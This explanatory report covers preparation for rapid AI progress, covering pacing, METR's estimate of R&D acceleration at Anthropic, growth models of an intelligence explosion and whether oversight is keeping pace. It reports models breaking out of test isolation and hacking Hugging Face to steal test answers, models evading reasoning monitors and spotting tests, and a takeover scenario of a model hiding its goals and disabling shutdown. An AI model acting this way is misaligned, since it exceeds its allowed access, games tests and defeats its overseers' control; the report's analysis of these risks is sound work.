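# Preparing for rapid AI progress: coordination, pacing and the balance between safety and capability work

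## What does it mean to prepare for a period of rapid AI progress?

Preparing for rapid AI progress means building tools, institutions and knowledge before AI systems become far more capable, because there may be too little time to build them afterwards. For decades this was mostly a topic for theorists. In 2026 company leaders and the White House also took it up, mainly because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of the people who make them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that if AI systems take over AI research, advances that would have taken years might arrive within months, faster than ordinary policymaking can follow. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI are among the paper's co-authors. It recommends that governments prepare responses in advance and activate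 them as evidence comes in.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It starts as a large neural network, a set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns its abilities through training instead of having them programmed by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of development. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers show the model worked examples and reward or penalise its answers, using human preferences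 or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Then they add filters, web access and other tools, and put the system to use. Some of these systems are agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run the models.

Two details of this process matter a good deal for preparation. First, test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and the same experts found that models had become better at telling tests from real use. Second, companies can start using a model before they release it. Chan and colleagues point out that systems that automate AI research are used inside companies first, so a large change could happen without anyone outside noticing.

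The companies that train such models are called frontier developers. At the end of 2026, the main American ones are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five signed a White House safety accord in September, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Strong Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

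### Capability, alignment and the transition period

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. Alignment means making it pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers and users intend. An incident from July 2026 shows the difference. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet through an unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the security test they were taking. The models were highly capable, but their alignment failed, and so did the isolation meant to contain them. Safety work, the research and engineering meant to prevent serious harm from AI, covers both problems. It includes alignment, testing,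 safeguards and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Recursive self-improvement happens when this work produces systems that are better at research than their predecessors, and those systems go on to build even better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good described the possible outcome in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. The term now means a very rapid rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. It could end in superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

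The transition period is the years in which AI goes from assisting human researchers to exceeding them in most fields. It has probably begun. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. It is much less clear when the period will end. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does so across all fields, which would give society more time.

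### Preparation, pacing and a pause

People often confuse three responses to this prospect, and the confusion matters because someone can support one and oppose the others.

Preparing for rapid AI progress means getting ready for an acceleration without changing today's rate of progress. Chan and colleagues divide this work into tracking how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer or constrain an acceleration, and helping society adapt to the results. Examples would include requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs and better protecting power grids and hospitals. That protection would be worth having even if nobody ever slowed AI development.

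Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

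A pause or halt stops the development of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a fixed pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while other AI research continued. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a conditional halt, prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

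Pacing can become a pause if a company may not continue training until its model passes a safety test and the model keeps failing. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, favoured such a rule for individual companies but thought, at least until the Hugging Face incident, that a general slowdown would be premature. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

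### The worry as a chain of claims

The central worry is that capability grows faster than safety work and institutions, that competition discourages anyone from waiting for them to catch up, and that some mistakes people make in the meantime cannot be undone. Each of these claims is empirical or strategic, so evidence can count for or against it.

Researchers can measure how fast AI capability grows. It is harder to establish whether automated AI research will make it grow much faster, because shortages of compute for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, or long training runs could limit the speedup.

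It is plausible that safety work and institutions will lag behind AI progress, but probably not everywhere. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to say hello. Officials also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful rules, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. But AI can also speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in computer security to move at similar speeds, because both are largely digital. They worry more about biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

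The strategic claim about competition is that a developer will lose ground to rivals if it holds back on its own. Past delays offer some evidence on whether that happens.

Irreversibility is the hardest of the four to test, since the clearest proof would be a disaster. Some cases are already certain. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, was recoverable. The company detected and contained it, and Amodei concedes that it did minimal economic damage. He fears that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within 6 to 12 months of the September essay. This is a forecast by one well-placed person.

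If one of the claims is wrong, it also matters which one. If safety research sped up as much as capability research, there would be little reason to slow down. If competition turned out to be weak, a worried company could wait, and nobody would need an international agreement. And if people could reverse every mistake, they could rely on learning from accidents.

### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

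- On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which went on to collect 31,810 signatures.
- Six months later the letter's organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that companies had not stopped because they were in a "race to the bottom".
- In March 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which they argued for early preparation on the ground that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.
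- In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage", in a 38-page essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered.
- On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- On 13 July more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates released "We Must Act Now", which the law firm CMS (2026) summarised as a call to prepare immediately for a change that could exceed the Industrial Revolution.
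- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.
- On 28 July employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier".
- In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* records.
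- On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.
- In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July statement consists of two paragraphs and a request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it.

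*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. It reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. How much this would speed up progress is hard to predict, but it warns of a serious danger that capabilities will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Industry, government and the wider society may therefore need an option to gain time to address new risks, strengthen security and improve oversight. Every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for deliberately pacing the whole frontier.

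The signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This work would build on existing efforts to monitor the release of frontier models. The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now, or say what the tools should be, who should control them or what would justify using them.

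So the statement calls for preparing to pace AI development. Many people took it for something stronger. For example, Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, told CNN's readers that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. The narrow wording was probably deliberate. As thezvi observed, it let people sign if they agreed only that someone should prepare, whatever they thought about slowing down today.

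By 19 September, 1,386 people had signed. Most did so at once. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the evening of 28 July, counts 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of these early signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The September list opens with very senior people, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Further down, it also includes non-researchers, among them recruiters, salespeople and a content producer. xAI was notably absent at the launch.

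Signatories make up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a tally that thezvi reproduces, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn. The statement is good evidence that many people at the top of these companies take the possibility of a dangerous acceleration seriously. It is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been wary of signing, or never seen it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

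By September, a hundred signatories had added personal comments, and their views differ widely. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, fears every path that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but signed to have the option of slowing down if it becomes so.

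Some doubt that pacing can be done well. Danny Sawyer of Google expects it to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a plan made in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Sutskever and Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, also warn that pacing done badly could make matters worse. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worries that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called the signature a conflicted endorsement because he opposes regulatory capture (companies bending rules in their own favour) and is wary of what governments might do with the technology.

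People at AI companies also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved, while Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Dylan Moore of OpenAI insists that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google thinks China has shown that it wants to collaborate, and he favors working with it.

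The meaning of "pace" is unsettled. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes slowing down to mean shifting more of the industry's effort into safety research without reducing the overall pace of research and development. Lauren Deason, who evaluates models at Meta, signed but asked for much more clarity about what the ability to pace the frontier would mean.

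## How fast is AI improving, and could it outrun the ability to control it?

AI is improving faster than it did two years ago, at least at the companies that have released data. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably causes most of the speedup. This is not yet an intelligence explosion, but it would become one if AI got better at research faster than the remaining research problems got harder.

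### The feedback loop

The loop has four steps. A company uses copies of its best model to write research code, run experiments and analyse the results. Some experiments lead to better ways to train or run models. The company uses these to build a new model that gets more out of the same chips. The new model then takes over the research and does more of it in the same time. Most technologies lack this last step, since a better battery, for example, does not speed up the chemists working on the next one.

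The loop's potential effect is easiest to see in an extreme case where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software quality here means the amount of research that AI can do per day on those chips. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling of software quality requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before. But the AI doing that research is also twice as productive, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r - 1).

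If r = 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much research as the last, and AI that is twice as productive finishes it in about 0.71 times as long. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and so twice as long. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
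| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

Taken literally, the model with r = 2 implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit outside the model must eventually stop the process.

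Diminishing returns to research prevent an intelligence explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1. The model already includes the fact that ideas get harder to find, which people often cite as a reason an explosion is impossible. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes more research than the last, and progress still accelerates.

It would also be hard to tell from a few years of data whether the true value of r is above or below 1. At r = 1.1, the fifth doubling would take 78% as long as the first, and at r = 0.9 it would take 136% as long. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference.

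### What could break the loop

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast.

Compute is another possible limit, because AIs doing research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. Doubling the number of AIs without adding chips will not double their results. They could partly make up for this by finding ways to get more from each chip. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks such efficiency gains are already a very large part of the acceleration.

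Some experiments also take a long time no matter how skilled the researcher is. According to the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. In the r = 2 example, the fifth doubling takes three months, so a company could barely finish one such run before the next improvement was due. It would have to rely on smaller experiments or on improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch.

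Finally, r could fall as researchers use up the easy ideas. METR looked for all these limits at Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

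### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on interviews and internal data, is a speedup of about 2 times on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

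The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

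*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the same boost OpenAI got earlier from training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced these models. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that, and Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later. Each company has therefore sped up once, but the industry as a whole has not sped up twice. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none.

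This is a good objection, and public data cannot rule it out. It is more convincing for late 2025, for which METR also credits other causes, than for autumn 2026, by which time METR thinks AI was contributing more.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models fits the data well, but only if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. The public models alone could plausibly be explained by a single jump followed by progress at about the old pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

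The biggest weakness of the assessment is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). It helps that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that METR lists ways it could be wrong. Its estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

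### OpenAI's training loss

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this loss as log-perplexity for models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model that produced the mathematics was equivalent to choosing among 2.1.

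*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots loss against release date for 13 of these models and fits two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other post-training, which the loss does not measure.

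The later drop may also be partly due to catching up. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI gives a fairly similar account, attributing most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

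The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Two broader capability indexes, ECI and MCI, do not show the same break. To explain this gap, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still a hypothesis. OpenAI's pre-training probably sped up sharply in 2026, but the loss data are weak evidence that AI was the cause.

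### Why the amount of code is a poor measure

Companies often report how much code AI writes for them. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code into its codebase per day as they did before AI.

That figure exaggerates research progress. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it for less valuable purposes, and long code can be badly written. More code also does little for a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to finish or doesn't know which experiment to run. Quality is also a problem. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark.

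Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents have made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

Staff's own estimates, collected in informal polls and interviews, are far higher. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

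Employees at an AI company could be 12 times as productive at some tasks while the company moves only twice as fast, because they still have to share chips and wait for training runs. Doubling overall progress is therefore much more significant than doubling individual productivity.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, drastically changed its forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

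They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

| What they extrapolated | Arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
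| --- | --- |
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speedup from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

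The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most depend on figures from METR or Anthropic, and an error in those figures would affect many of them together. Several also ignore the further speedup that more automation would bring, which would lead them to underestimate the pace of progress.

The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In early 2026, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Planning around any single date would be unwise when the forecasts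 change this much.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably set off an "avalanche" of pre-training advances as soon as 2027, like the one it recently set off in mathematics. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

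### The case for slower progress

In a November debate with Kokotajlo, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil thinks AI is still improving, and expects it to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. The two debaters agreed that even the lower probability is high enough to justify a serious plan.

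In September, the futurist Naam (2026) made a fuller case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* against an imminent explosion. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability would speed up research less than the one before, and that faster progress would require exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. The November evidence has made that last point out of date, but not the others.

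Forecasters often measure AI progress by the length of task AI can complete, based on how long a person would need. But benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts assume. Its best evidence is data from ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

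Naam and METR could both be right. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far it extends to messier ones. If much of AI research is deciding what to try and interpreting ambiguous results, Anthropic's models could keep getting better at well-specified tasks without automating the whole research process.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and they conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Rising cost alone doesn't show that r is low, since the cost would also rise at r = 2. The value of r depends on how fast the cost rises compared with AI's productivity, and their estimate is evidence for a lower r.

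Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where persistent AI systems suddenly found many results that people had missed. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a model, whereas OpenAI acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also grants that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

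The evidence for a real speedup is fairly strong, and the evidence that AI causes much of it is moderate. One year at one company is too little evidence to infer that the feedback loop will sustain itself.

### Is oversight falling behind?

Faster progress would be less worrying if people's ability to monitor and control AI improved just as quickly, but in some important ways that ability is getting worse.

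Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning models write out before they act. In August 2025 METR found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitoring. By December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers ask them to control what their reasoning reveals, these models also do so better than earlier ones could. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

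Tests of a model's behaviour are also becoming less reliable. METR researchers examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often detect that a setting looks fake or that a task is a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than in real use.

OpenAI expects both problems to get worse as its models improve. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI will help a lot with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make the full potential acceleration safe.

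Even measuring capability is getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That is a problem for anyone who wants to set a capability limit and know when a model has reached it.

Several developers also failed to contain models during security tests in 2026. The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models. OpenAI has also reported a breach of its own research infrastructure during testing on 19 July, two days before it disclosed the break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems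 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident. Google later confirmed one as well.

These incidents are poor evidence that the models wanted to escape human control, because the models were mostly pursuing tasks that people had set. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four cases. But companies will keep making configuration errors, so it matters whether a model holds back when it can do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute studied this after a Claude model attacked a real software project in one of the institute's own tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was real did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less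 but said more often that they were being tested, so they may be better aligned or just better at spotting a test.

Institutions have trouble keeping up too. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Christiano worries that if companies build superintelligence quickly, their risk assessments probably won't reveal a loss of control until it is too late to respond.

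## Which decisions cannot wait for better AI?

Some decisions cannot wait because they fall due before AI is good enough to help with them. Others cannot wait because people can make them only while nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, make this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They agree that alignment is vital, but think several other problems also need attention now. They are arguing against a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that only alignment matters because misaligned AI would take over and aligned AI would solve everything else.

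### A century of technology in a decade

Their argument begins with a thought experiment in which the inventions and discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all arrive within ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

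If people and institutions sped up by the same amount, the same events would just happen faster. But people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, so it would be more like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' notice.

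Rapid AI progress would speed up some fields more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few slow experiments, while drug development needs many. A design for a dangerous virus could therefore arrive well before a tested treatment.

### The estimate and its inputs

To work out how much research a compressed century would take, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from the economics of growth:

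growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects researchers partly duplicating each other's work, so 100 times as many researchers make research only about 30 times faster. The exponent −2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed the first value and estimated the second from data for 1930 to 2015.

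Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year, which in this model gives steady progress of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Making a century of progress in a decade requires 12.5% a year. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find. That is another 29-fold increase over the decade, for a total of about 620-fold. If effort instead grows smoothly, it must double roughly every year, which is about a thousandfold increase over the decade.

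They then estimate how much research AI could supply. The decade starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers together. In the conservative case, training runs have stopped growing by then and the software feedback loop never accelerates. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold.

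| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for a century in a decade | 2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Needed if physical work and equipment hold research back | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Supplied in the conservative case | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Supplied in the aggressive case, with a feedback loop | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the simple model, the conservative case yields more than 300 years of progress. (The paper's text at one point gives a ten billion-fold increase for this case, but its own inputs multiply to ten million. The conclusion holds with the smaller figure.)

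The allowance for physical work and equipment is reasonable. If these make up 30% of research inputs and don't grow, 10,000 times as much thinking is equivalent to about 630 times as much of every input.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how far research can proceed in parallel. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many AIs are available. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic formula, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. The case is weaker still if effort builds up steadily, because growth then reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. Average growth is about 10.6%, so the decade produces roughly 70 years of progress at the 1.5% rate, and this formula ignores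 that ideas get harder to find.

A full century of progress in a decade is therefore less certain than the huge margins in the table suggest, although institutions would struggle with 50 years' worth too. AI also hasn't yet reached the starting point of matching the world's researchers in every field. METR estimates that the pace of progress at one AI company, Anthropic, has doubled, but that is a much smaller change.

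### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term grand challenges for developments whose handling will significantly affect the value of present and future life. The main kinds are these:

- In an AI takeover, misaligned systems disempower people. A model could behave well during training and reveal its goals only after it had copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.
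- Highly destructive technologies could include insect-sized armed drones. One for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so someone might build them in secret.
- Power could become concentrated because rulers would need fewer supporters. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may abandon them, but an automated army could be completely loyal.
- A regime could lock in its values by giving them to AI systems and copying those systems unchanged, much as religions have preserved their scriptures for centuries.
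- Digital minds, meaning AI systems whose own interests might matter morally, would raise hard questions about rights. If every copy had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections.
- Claims on resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build large industries elsewhere in the solar system could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone.

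They also discuss competition that rewards recklessness, AI that distorts public debate, and the danger of missing out on enormous benefits.

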